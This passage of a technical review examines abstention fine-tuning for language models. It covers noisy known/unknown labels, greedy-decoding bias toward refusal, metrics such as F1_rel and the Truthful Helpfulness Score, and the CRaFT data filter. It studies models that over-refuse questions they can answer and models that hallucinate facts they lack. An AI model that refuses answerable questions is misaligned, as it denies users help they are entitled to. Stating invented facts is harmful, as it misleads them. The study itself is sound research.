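Their explanation for these conflicts is less convincing. They argue that the softmax function, which turns the model's raw scores into probabilities, can jump when the hidden state changes slightly. But softmax is continuous, so its output can change steeply but not jump. The jump comes from the threshold, which gives opposite labels to questions with sampled accuracies of 0.4 and 0.5.

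Refusals may also spread to similar questions more easily than correct answers do, because every unknown question trains the same words, while each known question trains its own answer. Training on "Danube" makes "I don't know" less likely for a similar river question, but it also makes "Danube" more likely, which is usually the wrong answer. This follows from the equation but would need an experiment to confirm.

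### How far the switch moves

Consider a group of questions that the model processes alike, and let $u$ be the share of them that are truly known, meaning that $p \ge \tau$. Suppose the labelling procedure marks a share $a$ of the known questions as unknown and a share $b$ of the unknown ones as known. The share with the label "known" is then

$$\tilde u = (1-a)\,u + b\,(1-u).$$

The model switches from refusing to answering at $\tilde u = 1/2$. Solving for $u$ gives the true share of known questions at which this happens:

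$$u^* = \frac{1/2 - b}{1-a-b}.$$

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues prove this result for two-way classifiers in general in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, provided that $a + b < 1$. With perfect labels, $u^*$ is 1/2, so the model answers when it knows the answers to most of the questions in the group. If label errors are more common in one direction, $u^*$ moves away from 1/2.

| Known labelled unknown ($a$) | Unknown labelled known ($b$) | Switch ($u^*$) | Result |
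|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.67 | Excess abstention |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | Excess hallucination |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | No shift |

If a group of 100 questions contains 60 known ones, then with $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, 42 of the known questions are correctly labeled "known" and 4 of the 40 unknown ones are wrongly labeled "known". Only 46 of the 100 labels are "known", so the model refuses the whole group. With the rates swapped to $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$, a group with only 40 known questions gets 36 correct "known" labels and 18 wrong ones. That total of 54 is enough for the model to answer every question, including the 60 it should have refused.

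If $a$ reaches 1/2, the model refuses even when it knows the answer to every question in the group. The all-ten rule can easily push $a$ that high. It gives the label "unknown" to most questions with $p = 0.9$, so a model trained on a large group of them would learn to refuse them all.

The second kind of damage comes from unknown questions labeled "known", which train the model to state specific facts it does not have. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, argue that such targets reward plausible guessing. They split the responses in an instruction-tuning dataset into individual claims and asked the untrained model several questions about each one. They then removed the claims it could not recall consistently and, where too little was left, replaced the response with a refusal.

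They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B separately on the original and the edited data, and asked each model for biographies of 500 people. The share of supported claims rose from 36% with the original data to 56% with the edited data. Refusals also rose from 4 to 252, mostly for people about whom the model trained on the original data had made things up, so the higher share must come partly from skipping difficult people. Because biographies are long texts, the result supports the general claim about guessing more than it measures the effect of $b$ on short questions.

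Training can also make a correct label wrong. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 questions that it already answered well, then retested it on the questions for which its accuracy had been below 0.5. Accuracy rose on 69% of these questions in MMLU and on 12% in TriviaQA. They use the term "dynamic conflict" for the mismatch between the model's improved knowledge and its old "I don't know" targets, which would add to $a$. But the percentages include any increase, even one from 0.1 to 0.2, which leaves a question unknown at a threshold of 0.5. They are therefore upper limits on the share of labels that became wrong in that run.

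### When label errors cancel out

Noisy labels on borderline questions may not be enough to explain excess abstention and hallucination. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) allows the chance of a wrong label to vary from one example to the next. It proves that the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best one for the clean labels if each example's label is equally likely to flip in either direction, with a probability below 1/2. Under these conditions, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the noise would not move the point where the model switches between answering and abstaining, however concentrated it was at the boundary.

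Labels based on a single answer strengthen the objection. Each label is "known" with probability $p$, so the share of "known" labels in a group equals, on average, the group's mean $p$. With unlimited data, cross-entropy training would drive the probability of answering to that value. Switching from abstaining to answering when this probability reaches 1/2 would then be the right policy for $\tau = 0.5$, even though these are the noisiest labels in use.

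Most labelling rules have unequal flip rates. With ten answers and a threshold of 0.5, the flip rates are 37% at $p = 0.4$ and 17% at $p = 0.6$, which would move the switch to just under 0.3 in a group made up of these two types of question. The all-ten rule is skewed in the other direction.

If the flip rates were known and the same for all questions, simply moving the threshold for answering would fix the problem. Natarajan and colleagues show that the threshold should be $\tilde u = (1-a+b)/2$ instead of 1/2. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, the model should answer once 40% of the labels in a group are "known". *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (2019) also finds that models trained on noisy labels make the same decisions as models trained on clean labels once the threshold is corrected.

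For abstention data, though, these rates are unknown and differ between questions. A grader that rejects valid alternative names raises $a$ in topics where things have many names, and lucky guesses raise $b$ on multiple-choice questions. No single correction fits both, and a model trained on the mixture can abstain too often in one topic and hallucinate too often in another. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, study noise that depends on both the example and its true label. They prove a lower bound on the error proportional to the average noise rate, and conclude that learning a reliable model from noisy examples also requires some clean examples or strong assumptions about the data.

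Real training sets are also small. Suppose the model treats a new question like the majority of the 25 most similar training questions, and 60% of such questions are truly known. With clean labels, the majority is "unknown" 15% of the time by chance, and the model abstains. If a fifth of known questions are mislabeled "unknown" and a fifth of unknown questions are mislabeled "known", only 56% of the labels are "known" on average, and the majority is "unknown" 27% of the time. Making up for this would take about 2.8 times as many training questions. In groups where most questions are unknown, the same chance variation makes the model answer questions it should refuse, so label noise causes both kinds of error even when it is equally likely in either direction.

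Menon and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how much noise is harmful. They trained classifiers to tell apart two handwritten digits, flipping training labels more often near the boundary between the digits, and tested them on clean labels. For the digits 0 and 9, the accuracy of a regularised least-squares classifier fell from 99.4% with almost no flips to 98.5% with 12% of the labels flipped, 89.9% with 27% and 74.1% with 38%. Some of the decline may be due to the method, since one better suited to the noise reached 92.4% with 27% flipped.

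If that pattern carried over to language models, the estimated 12% of wrong labels with ten answers per question would be tolerable, but the estimated 25% with single answers would not. It may not carry over, because a linear classifier of digits has far fewer ways to fit errors than a language model with billions of weights.

Memorisation makes those extra ways to fit errors harmful. *Analysis of classifiers robust to noisy labels* (2021) notes that deep networks easily overfit wrong labels. *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* (2024) fine-tuned language models on reasoning problems for six passes over the data. At some learning rates, the models' outputs came to match the training solutions closely. Abstention fine-tuning often makes several passes too. Zhu and colleagues and *Purging the Gray Zone* both use three.

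A model that memorises its training labels repeats their errors on new questions. Suppose it treats each new question like the training question it most resembles. In a group where 90% of the questions are known and a fifth of the labels in each direction are wrong, 74% of the labels are "known". The memorising model therefore refuses 26% of new questions, compared with 10% if the labels were clean, while a model that learned the group's average would answer them all. In a group where only 10% of the questions are known, the memorising model answers 26% of new questions, again compared with 10%. Memorised noise therefore increases both abstention and hallucination, whereas moving the threshold for abstaining reduces one error but increases the other.

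### Why greedy decoding can favour refusal

"I don't know" is one string, while the probability of answering is split among every answer the model might give. Greedy decoding can therefore produce a refusal even when answering is more likely overall. Suppose a fine-tuned model puts 55% of its probability on answers and 45% on "I don't know". If its top answer has 60% of the answer probability, that answer has a total probability of only 33%, so greedy decoding outputs "I don't know".

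In general, if the top answer has a share $c$ of the answer probability, it wins only when $sc > 1-s$, which means

$$s > \frac{1}{1+c}.$$

When the model is sure of its answer, $c$ is close to 1 and the switch point stays near 1/2. It rises to 0.625 when $c = 0.6$, and to 0.71 in the earlier example of a question with one answer at 40% and six at 10%. The model would therefore tend to refuse most when its answers are spread out, as they often are for borderline questions.

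This also weakens the argument that symmetric noise is harmless. Menon and colleagues show that equal flip rates leave the model's threshold for answering unchanged only if it is 1/2. If greedy decoding has already set the threshold at 0.625, and a fifth of known questions are labeled unknown and a fifth of unknown questions are labeled known, the model answers only when the true share of known questions exceeds $(0.625-0.2)/0.6 = 0.71$, so the noise adds to the excess abstention.

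The size of the effect depends on how the replies are worded. Greedy decoding chooses one token at a time, so the probabilities of answers that begin with the same word add together at the first step. Zhang and colleagues' sixteen stock phrases of ignorance would also split the refusal probability, unless most of them start with the same word. Sampling at temperature 1.0 does not have this bias, so the model in the illustration would answer 55% of the time.

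### A before-and-after case on TriviaQA

Zhu and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA with greedy decoding, before and after fine-tuning it on 10,000 questions. The table gives the results as percentages of all test questions. Refusals are the remainder after correct and wrong answers.

| Version of the model | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 66.8 | 33.2 | 0.0 |
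| Untrained, with a prompt that allows refusal | 53.9 | 20.8 | 25.3 |
| Fine-tuned on unmodified answers | 55.0 | 38.1 | 6.9 |
| Fine-tuned on known and unknown labels | 45.4 | 13.2 | 41.4 |

Abstention fine-tuning cut wrong answers by 20.0 percentage points and correct answers by 21.4. Refusing the same number of questions at random would have cut wrong answers by about 14 points and correct ones by 28, so the model learned something about which questions to refuse. But the prompt alone achieved much of this. Compared with the prompted model, the fine-tuned model gave 7.6 points fewer wrong answers and 8.5 fewer correct ones, so its additional refusals replaced slightly more correct answers than wrong ones.

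Abstention accounts for only part of the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning on unmodified answers reduced accuracy by 11.8 points, although the resulting model refused only 6.9% of the questions. Wrong answers rose by 4.9 points, so this training made some of the model's answers worse. The 11.8 points can't be subtracted directly from the 21.4, because the two training sets were different. Only 2,000 questions in the abstention set had answers as targets, and the labelling procedure had selected them as questions the model knew.

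The other 8,000 questions had "I don't know" as their target, and this mix could cause excess abstention even if every label were correct. Just under half of the TriviaQA training questions had a sampled accuracy below 0.5. If the labels used that threshold, an unknown question was more than four times as likely as a known one to enter the training set. In a group of similar questions, 81% would then have to be known for half of the group's training targets to be answers. This shift from 0.5 to 0.81 is larger than any in the table of flip rates above.

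The mix of known and unknown training questions may also explain why correct and wrong answers rose together when *Purging the Gray Zone* raised the share of known questions. Changing the mix would produce this pattern by shifting the point at which the model switches from answering to abstaining, without making it any better or worse at telling known questions from unknown ones. The paper instead concludes that abstention fine-tuning cannot eliminate both kinds of error at once. To isolate the effect of noise, an experiment would have to keep the mix fixed and change only how many labels are wrong. *Purging the Gray Zone* gets closer to this by comparing training questions at different distances from its probe's boundary.

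## How to measure whether the training helped

A model can always give fewer wrong answers by refusing more questions, so fewer hallucinations do not show that abstention fine-tuning worked. The training helped only if the model mainly refuses questions it would otherwise have got wrong. To check this, researchers compare the model's replies before and after training. They can use several scores, and two of these can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

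### Crossing the old result with the new one

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, classified each test question by what the model did before training (right, wrong or "I don't know") and what it did afterwards. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, use a smaller version for an initial model that always answers:

| Initial model | Trained model right | Trained model wrong | Trained model abstains |
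|---|---|---|---|
| Right ("known") | $N_1$ | $N_2$ | $N_3$ |
| Wrong ("unknown") | – | $N_4$ | $N_5$ |

Here $N_3$ counts excess abstentions, $N_4$ counts excess hallucinations, and $N_2$ counts correct answers that became wrong after training. Yang and colleagues turn $N_3$ and $N_4$ into rates. If the model refused no questions before training, their over-conservativeness score is $N_3/(N_1+N_2+N_3)$, the share of known questions the trained model refuses. Their prudence score is $N_5/(N_4+N_5)$, the share of unknown questions it refuses, excluding any it now answers correctly.

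An and Xu use F1 scores, which take the harmonic mean of a precision and a recall. For answering, precision is the share of the trained model's answers that are right, $N_1/(N_1+N_2+N_4)$, and recall is the share of known questions it still gets right, $N_1/(N_1+N_2+N_3)$. For abstaining, precision is the share of refusals that fall on unknown questions, $N_5/(N_3+N_5)$, and recall is the prudence score. This gives

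$$F1_{ans} = \frac{2N_1}{2N_1+2N_2+N_3+N_4}, \qquad F1_{abs} = \frac{2N_5}{2N_5+N_3+N_4},$$

and a combined score, which they call reliability:

$$F1_{rel} = \frac{2\,F1_{ans}\,F1_{abs}}{F1_{ans}+F1_{abs}}.$$

A model that refuses everything has an $F1_{ans}$ of zero, and one that refuses nothing has an $F1_{abs}$ of zero, so both get an $F1_{rel}$ of zero.

The table has no count for questions that went from wrong to right. Two hypothetical models that Zhu and colleagues used to test older scores show why that count matters. Both start from a model that gets 50 of 100 questions right.

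| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right before: now right / wrong / abstains | 30 / 10 / 10 | 25 / 10 / 15 |
| Wrong before: now right / wrong / abstains | 0 / 10 / 40 | 5 / 5 / 40 |
| Total right / wrong / abstained | 30 / 20 / 50 | 30 / 15 / 55 |
| $F1_{rel}$ | 0.69 | 0.66 |

Model 2 is better than Model 1 because it gives as many right answers and fewer wrong ones, yet its $F1_{rel}$ is lower. Adding Model 2's five new right answers to $N_1$ only makes the two scores equal.

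The missing cell can be large. An and Xu trained Llama3-8B-Instruct with their own method and raised its share of right answers on ParaRel from 48.8% to 59.4%, so at least 10.6% of the questions went from wrong to right. This model's $F1_{rel}$ was 74.3 (they multiply all scores by 100). The entropy version of R-Tuning scored slightly higher, at 75.2, although it answered only 40.5% of the questions correctly. The combined score doesn't show that it was better at abstaining but much worse at answering.

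$F1_{rel}$ also has no fixed zero point. If a model with initial accuracy $a$ abstains on a random share $r$ of the questions and otherwise answers as before, the formulas above reduce to

$$F1_{rel} = \frac{4}{\dfrac{1}{a(1-a)} + \dfrac{1}{r(1-r)}}.$$

This is largest at $r = 1/2$, so the best random policy is to flip a coin for each question. *Purging the Gray Zone* gives Llama3-8B-Instruct's initial accuracy as 65.6% on TriviaQA and 6.8% on SimpleQA. At those accuracies, coin-flipping would score 47 and 20. In the same paper, R-Tuning scored 74.4 on TriviaQA, well above chance, but its score of 25.4 on SimpleQA was only about five points above chance, although the model refused nearly all the questions it should have refused.

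### The Truthful Helpfulness Score

Zhu and colleagues wanted a single score that does not depend on sorting each test question into known or unknown. Their Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS) needs only four totals: the shares of right and wrong answers before training, $c_0$ and $w_0$, and after training, $c$ and $w$. They plot each model as a point, with right answers on the horizontal axis and wrong answers on the vertical one, and draw a line from the origin through the initial model. A trained model below this line has lost proportionally more wrong answers than right ones. The score is the area of the triangle formed by the origin and the two models, divided by the largest area possible. Written with cross products, it simplifies to

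$$\text{THS} = \frac{c\,w_0 - w\,c_0}{w_0} = c - w\,\frac{c_0}{w_0}.$$

Random abstention scores zero. If a model refuses a random share $r$ of the questions, both totals shrink by the same factor, and

$$\text{THS} = (1-r)\,c_0 - (1-r)\,w_0\,\frac{c_0}{w_0} = 0.$$

A model that refuses exactly the questions it used to get wrong scores $c_0$, and only a model that answers everything correctly scores 1.

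We can check the formula against published MMLU results for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Before training, the model got 66.8% of questions right and 33.1% wrong. After fine-tuning on ordinary known and unknown labels, it got 63.9% right and 21.6% wrong. The score is therefore $63.9 - 21.6 \times 66.8/33.1 = 20.3$. The published score is 20.4, and rounding explains the difference.

The fixed zero is useful because hallucination can fall sharply even when the model is no better than chance at choosing which questions to refuse. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned this model on TriviaQA labels and tested it on Natural Questions. Wrong answers fell from 59.7% of the questions to 25.6%, but right answers fell from 40.3% to 17.2%. The THS was −0.1, so the model did no better than if it had refused 57% of the questions at random.

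Like $F1_{rel}$, THS combines things that a reader may want to keep apart. Let $k = c + w$ be the share of questions the trained model answers, $e = w/k$ the error rate among its answers, and $e_0$ the initial model's error rate. Then

$$\text{THS} = k\left(1 - \frac{e}{e_0}\right).$$

A model that answers 40% of the questions with half the old error rate scores 0.2, the same as a model that answers 80% with three quarters of the old error rate, though the two would suit very different users.

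THS also rises when a model learns to answer more questions correctly. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on MMLU questions with their ordinary answers and no refusals. The fine-tuned model never abstained, got 69.5% right and 30.5% wrong, and had a THS of 8.0. The model trained to abstain scored 20.4, but some of that may come from the same improvement in answering.

The penalty THS sets for mistakes is harder to justify. THS subtracts $c_0/w_0$ right answers for each wrong one. If the initial model always answers, this is the earlier scoring rule with $\tau$ set to that model's accuracy, up to a scale factor. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, one mistake cancels 2.0 right answers on TriviaQA but only 0.7 on Natural Questions, yet a user's tolerance for mistakes has no reason to depend on how accurate the model was before training. THS is therefore good for checking whether abstention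 beats chance, but weak for comparing results across datasets or across models with different initial accuracies.

### Error against the share of questions answered

Two models that answer different numbers of questions are hard to compare using a single score for each. The usual solution is to report the two quantities in the THS formula separately. Terven and colleagues call them coverage (the share of questions answered) and selective risk (the share of those answers that are wrong).

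A curve then shows how risk changes with coverage. The researcher ranks the model's answers by some measure of confidence, computes the error rate among the top tenth, then does the same for the top fifth, and so on up to all the answers. Random ranking gives a flat line at the model's overall error rate. For a model that gets two thirds of the questions right, perfect ranking gives no errors up to 67% coverage, then an error rate that climbs to 33% at full coverage. A method whose curve lies below another's makes fewer mistakes at every level of coverage.

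A model trained to say "I don't know" gives only one point on a curve of error rate against the share of questions answered, because under greedy decoding it either answers a question or does not. Using the probability it puts on the opening of a refusal as the confidence measure, and varying the threshold, could provide the other points. Cheng and colleagues' model with adjustable caution would also give a point for each of its ten settings.

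Terven and colleagues kept Qwen3-14B's answers fixed and compared two ways of deciding which ones to show. One was a filter that used the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be right, recalibrated on graded examples. The other was a selector, a copy of the model trained further to judge answers. Across thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, replacing the filter with the selector raised average coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the pooled error rate from 23.0% to 14.5%.

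These averages combine two very different situations. At 0.85 the filter showed only two answers out of 2,000, too few to estimate its error rate reliably. At 0.65 both methods answered about 40% of the questions, and the error rate was 23.0% for the filter and 16.2% for the selector. The comparison at 0.65 is therefore clearer evidence that the selector ranks answers better.

A selector can rank questions well and still use a poor threshold for refusing them. On Natural Questions, the selector cut the error rate from 63.6% to 43.0%, but its average score at these thresholds was still below zero, so refusing every question would have scored higher. A curve alone would not show this, so a paper should also mark the point on the curve where the model operates.

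### Test labels have the same defect as training labels

$F1_{rel}$ and the two rates from Yang and colleagues require labeling each test question as known or unknown, and each label is based on a single answer. Yang and colleagues sample ten answers per question to estimate accuracy when they label their training questions, but they label each test question from one greedy answer. *Purging the Gray Zone* also counts a test question as known if the initial model's single answer was correct.

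Greedy decoding makes that one answer repeatable, but not necessarily typical of the model's answers. If the right answer has a probability of 41% and a wrong one 39%, the question counts as known, but a small change in the prompt could reverse the label. The prompts do change in *Purging the Gray Zone*, where the initial model sees six example questions with answers, while the trained models see three with answers and three with "I don't know".

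The damage is clearest on questions that the model has an even chance of answering correctly. Suppose there are 100 such questions, each answer is sampled independently, and training has not changed what the model knows. About 50 questions will be labeled "known" and about 50 "unknown", even though the model is equally likely to answer any of them correctly.

If the user's threshold is 0.8, the model should refuse all of these borderline questions. A model that does so gets 50 excess abstentions in the table, when the correct number is zero. A model that answers them all gives about 50 wrong answers, all of them excess hallucinations. The table shows only 25 as excess hallucinations, because the other 25 fall on "known" questions and look like forgetting. If the threshold is 0.3, the model should answer all of the questions, and the 25 wrong answers on "unknown" questions are not excess hallucinations.

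This limits how high the score can go. Suppose a model always gets 40% of the test questions right, always gets 30% wrong, and has an even chance on the remaining 30%. If it answers only the first group, it behaves perfectly for a threshold of 0.8, and if it also answers the even-chance group, it behaves perfectly for a threshold of 0.3. Its $F1_{rel}$ is 0.85 in both cases. Published differences between methods are often only a few points, much less than the 15 points this model loses while behaving perfectly.

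THS mostly avoids this problem because it uses totals, and with 11,313 test questions it hardly matters which borderline ones the model happened to get right. But you can't tell from totals whether a low score comes from refusing easy questions or from answering ones the model had almost no chance of getting right.

Reporting results by band of sampled accuracy separates the two errors better. The researcher samples, say, 20 answers to each test question from the initial model, groups the questions by the fraction correct into five bands from 0–0.2 to 0.8–1.0, and reports the trained model's shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals in each band. With a threshold of 0.5, the borderline questions fall in the middle band, while refusals in the top band are clearly excess abstention and wrong answers in the bottom band are clearly excess hallucination.

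Sampling error still moves some questions into a neighbouring band, but rarely further. A question with $p = 0.9$ lands in the top band 96% of the time and practically never in the middle one. Sorting the TriviaQA test questions into bands takes about 226,000 answers, roughly a quarter of the number needed to label the whole training set with ten answers per question.

Bands do not fix grading errors. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 replies, with a language model proposing labels and one person checking them, and found 40 correct answers that exact matching had marked wrong. They chose the sample to cover different kinds of cases, so 40 in 150 is not an estimate of the overall rate. In their main comparison on TriviaQA, the corrections only reduced the selector's advantage in average score from 0.0183 to 0.0180. Grading errors that affect both methods equally don't change the difference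 between their scores, but they still distort the bands.

Graders can also disagree about what counts as abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to detect abstention, and this grader was right on 88% of a human-labelled sample. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), a language-model grader counted 20% of one reasoning model's replies as abstentions, while a search for set phrases in the first sentence counted 1%. Models fine-tuned on one fixed refusal sentence are easier to grade, but the comparison models without this fine-tuning may hedge in many ways.

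Kirichenko and colleagues avoid the problem of labelling questions as known or unknown to a model, because their labels depend only on the question. Nobody can answer a mathematics problem with its essential facts removed. Precision, recall and F1 for abstention are therefore straightforward to interpret. But they measure whether a model detects unanswerable questions, and a model could be good at that and poor at detecting which trivia questions it can't answer.

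### Controls for testing a filter

Many proposed remedies remove borderline questions from the training data. This changes several things at once, and any of them could alter the scores even if the removed labels were no less reliable than the rest.

Filtering the training set can affect the results simply by making it smaller. If a filter keeps a quarter of the questions, and the batch size and number of passes stay the same, the number of weight updates also falls to about a quarter. The model then has less opportunity to memorise labels or lose existing knowledge. The right comparison is with a random subset of the same size, trained in the same way, because a comparison with the full dataset cannot separate the effect of cleaner labels from the effect of shorter training.

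The mix of known and unknown questions matters at least as much. When *Purging the Gray Zone* raised the share of known examples among 20,000 training questions, right and wrong answers both became more common. The increase was strong on TriviaQA and SciQ, where the initial models had been fairly accurate, and smaller on Natural Questions and SimpleQA. Someone who counted only right answers could conclude that raising the share cures excess abstention, and someone who counted only wrong answers could conclude that lowering it cures hallucination.

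A filter can accidentally change the mix of known and unknown questions, since those it removes may be mostly one kind. The random subset should therefore contain the same number of each kind as the filtered set. In all their runs with refusals, Zhu and colleagues keep the total number of questions the same and use one known question for every four unknown. *Purging the Gray Zone* compares training sets of equal size, but picks questions by their distance from the probe's boundary regardless of their labels, so the mix can vary.

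Even with matched training data, models may answer different shares of the test questions. Moon compared two methods on twelve checkpoints of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One method told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The other made the model answer everything and showed an answer only if the model's recalibrated estimate that it was right exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the second method scored clearly higher, but it also answered 46% of the questions, while the first answered 7%. When Moon made both methods answer the same number of questions, their accuracy differed by only 2 to 4 points, which could have been chance. Most of the second method's gain therefore probably came from answering more questions rather than from choosing better which ones to answer.

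The wording of a test prompt can greatly change how often a model answers. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain according to a threshold in the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, the model answered about 1% of the questions, but when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words, it answered over 93%. Evaluators should check that a filter's advantage holds under a second prompt wording before attributing it to better labels.

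Each comparison needs several training runs with different random seeds. Terven and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning works better when the penalty for mistakes follows the threshold in the prompt. In three runs, the average score on TriviaQA changed by +0.051, +0.075 and −0.019. Either of the first two runs would have looked like a success on its own, and the third would have looked like a failure. The 99% interval for the average change includes zero. The selector's gains over the filter were smaller but much steadier, between 0.016 and 0.020 in all three runs.

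## Filtering by the consistency of the model's answers

The simplest way to deal with unreliable labels is to drop the questions most likely to have them. A researcher can sample ten answers to each question from the model, label the question known if all ten are right and unknown if all ten are wrong, and drop the rest. *Purging the Gray Zone* uses this filter as a comparison method, called R-Tuning-01. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B scored an $F1_{rel}$ of 76.2 with this filter, compared with 75.0 with plain R-Tuning and 77.6 with the paper's own filter.

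### What the all-or-nothing filter keeps

A question that the model answers correctly with probability $p$ survives the filter with probability

$$p^{10} + (1-p)^{10}.$$

| True chance $p$ | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

The figures are the same for $1 - p$ as for $p$, so a question with $p = 0.1$ also passes the filter 35% of the time, almost always with the label "unknown".

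If every value of $p$ were equally common, the filter would keep 18% of the questions. At a threshold of 0.5, about 0.05% of labels would be wrong because of chance in the sampling, compared with 12% without the filter.

The filter is less suitable for someone who wants a cautious model. If the threshold for a known question is 0.8, a question with $p = 0.6$ should be labelled unknown, but it is 58 times as likely to get ten right answers as ten wrong ones. Few such questions pass the filter, and nearly all of those that do get the wrong label. The training set therefore has almost no examples of refusing a question that the model gets right about half the time. The filter has no threshold to adjust, and how the trained model treats borderline questions depends on how it generalises from easy and very hard ones.

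The filter also misses errors that repeat in all ten answers. If the model always answers "Mark Twain" and a strict grader rejects it because the reference answer is "Samuel Clemens", the question looks clearly "unknown". Filtering makes such errors a larger share of the training set because it removes other questions. If 2% of all questions had this defect and the filter kept 18% of the rest, the defective ones would make up about 10% of the filtered set.

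### The two conflicts that CRaFT targets

Zhu and colleagues designed a more elaborate filter, CRaFT (Certainty Represented Knowledge Flow for Refusal-Aware Instruction Tuning), to reduce excess abstention. They attribute excess abstention to static conflict, where similar questions have opposite targets, and dynamic conflict, where the model learns to answer a question whose target is still "I don't know".

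The paper's example of static conflict is a pair of questions about airports. Asked which city has Chicago O'Hare International Airport, the model correctly answers "Chicago". It also answers "Chicago" for Chicago Rockford International Airport, which is in Rockford. The two questions have similar hidden states, but the first is correctly labeled "Chicago" and the second is correctly labeled "I don't know".

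The conflict rate is the share of unknown questions that have a close match among the known ones. It fell substantially when Zhu and colleagues selected questions by certainty as well as accuracy. A smaller known set can explain some of a fall like this, because each unknown question has fewer possible matches, so even a random subset of the known questions would tend to have a lower conflict rate. The comparison is only informative if the two known sets are the same size.

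The paper's example of dynamic conflict is a question about how many Scottish league teams have names ending in "United". The original model gives the wrong number, so the target becomes "I don't know". Partway through training, the model gives the right number, but the target stays the same, so training now pushes the model to refuse a question it can answer.

### How CRaFT selects training questions

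The procedure has six steps.

1. Measure the model's accuracy $\mu$ and certainty $\sigma$ on every question. On TriviaQA, both come from ten answers sampled at temperature 1.0. Accuracy is the share that exactly match the reference. For certainty, a small separate model turns each answer into a vector, and $\sigma$ is the average cosine similarity between pairs of these vectors.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 1,000 questions that it already answers correctly with very high probability. This is "rehearsal training".
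3. Measure accuracy again with the copy.
4. Set aside the questions with $\mu$ at or above the threshold as candidates for "known". Of the rest, discard those whose accuracy rose during rehearsal.
5. Take the most certain of the known candidates and the least certain of the unknown ones, and make "I don't know" the target for the latter.
6. Fine-tune the original model on this selection.

On MMLU, where accuracy is the probability of the correct letter, certainty is the negative entropy of the four letter probabilities,

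$$\sigma = \sum_{a \in \{A,B,C,D\}} p(a)\ln p(a),$$

which is 0 when the model is sure and $-\ln 4$ when all four letters are equally likely. The paper prints this formula with a minus sign in front, which would give the highest certainty to the least certain model. Its formula for the change in accuracy also has a misprint, because it subtracts certainty from accuracy. The text and the algorithm require

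$$\Delta\mu = \mu_{\text{after}} - \mu_{\text{before}}.$$

Unlike step 4 above, the published algorithm keeps an unknown question only if its accuracy fell, whereas the caption of a diagram in the paper excludes only questions whose accuracy rose. On TriviaQA, a question with ten wrong answers has an accuracy of zero, which cannot fall, so the algorithm as printed would drop every question the model always got wrong. With a threshold of 0.5, it would train the model to refuse only questions it had answered correctly one to four times in ten. The caption's rule seems more sensible, but it is unclear from the paper which rule the experiments used.

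The MMLU figures are also inconsistent. Of 5,175 questions with an accuracy below 0.5, 3,571 improved during rehearsal, which leaves at most 1,604 to label "unknown". But the stated design has 5,000 training questions, with four unknown for each known, and so needs 4,000 unknown questions. The threshold, the total or the mix must have differed from the one stated. A different mix would matter most, because the share of "I don't know" targets can by itself change how often a model abstains.

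### Questions the model always gets wrong

The all-or-nothing filter and CRaFT differ most in how they treat wrong answers that the model gives consistently. The table shows how each would treat five patterns of ten answers at a threshold of 0.5, using the caption's rule for CRaFT and assuming that rehearsal does not raise the accuracy.

| Ten sampled answers | All-or-nothing filter | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|
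| Ten right | Known | Known, high priority |
| Ten wrong, all the same | Unknown | Usually dropped |
| Ten wrong, all different | Unknown | Unknown, high priority |
| Four right, six different wrong ones | Dropped | Unknown, medium priority |
| Six right, four different wrong ones | Dropped | Usually dropped |

Consistent wrong answers are worth dropping because, if the model's confidence in them is as high as in its right answers, it may have no internal signal that separates the two. Training it to refuse some of those questions could then make it refuse questions it can answer correctly. Dropping them also removes the "Mark Twain" kind of grading error.

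But users most need the model to abstain on these questions, because it will give the same false answer every time and asking again won't reveal the error. If the training set contains no such questions, the model learns to treat certainty as a reason to answer. Consistent errors are also common. In Pinhanez and colleagues' low-temperature trials, deepseek-llm-7b made them on a third of the questions.

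CRaFT also keeps some questions that the all-or-nothing filter is meant to remove. If a model answers a question correctly four times and gives six different wrong answers, its certainty is low, so the question can end up in CRaFT's unknown set even though its label is unreliable. CRaFT selects for clear differences in certainty, which only partly overlaps with selecting for reliable labels.

### Is certainty a better guide than accuracy?

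Zhu and colleagues prefer certainty to accuracy because they think certainty changes smoothly with the hidden state, while accuracy can jump. But softmax prevents such jumps in the model's probabilities, and if those probabilities could jump, certainty could too, because the entropy in their certainty measure depends on them.

A better argument is that the model's certainty does not depend on which answer is true. For the two airports, nearly identical hidden states could lead to the answer "Chicago" with nearly identical certainty. The answer is right for O'Hare and wrong for Rockford because of where the airports are, and the model may not represent that difference. If so, labels based on accuracy train it to separate questions it can't tell apart, while a split based on certainty uses something it can compute from its own state.

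This makes the labels easier to learn, but not necessarily more accurate. CRaFT would probably drop the Rockford question because the model answers it confidently. It would keep the O'Hare question, and the training data would then favour answering "Chicago" to both.

### What CRaFT gained

Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each part of the filter alone and with both parts together. The table gives right and wrong answers as percentages of all test questions, along with THS, the score on which random abstention gets zero.

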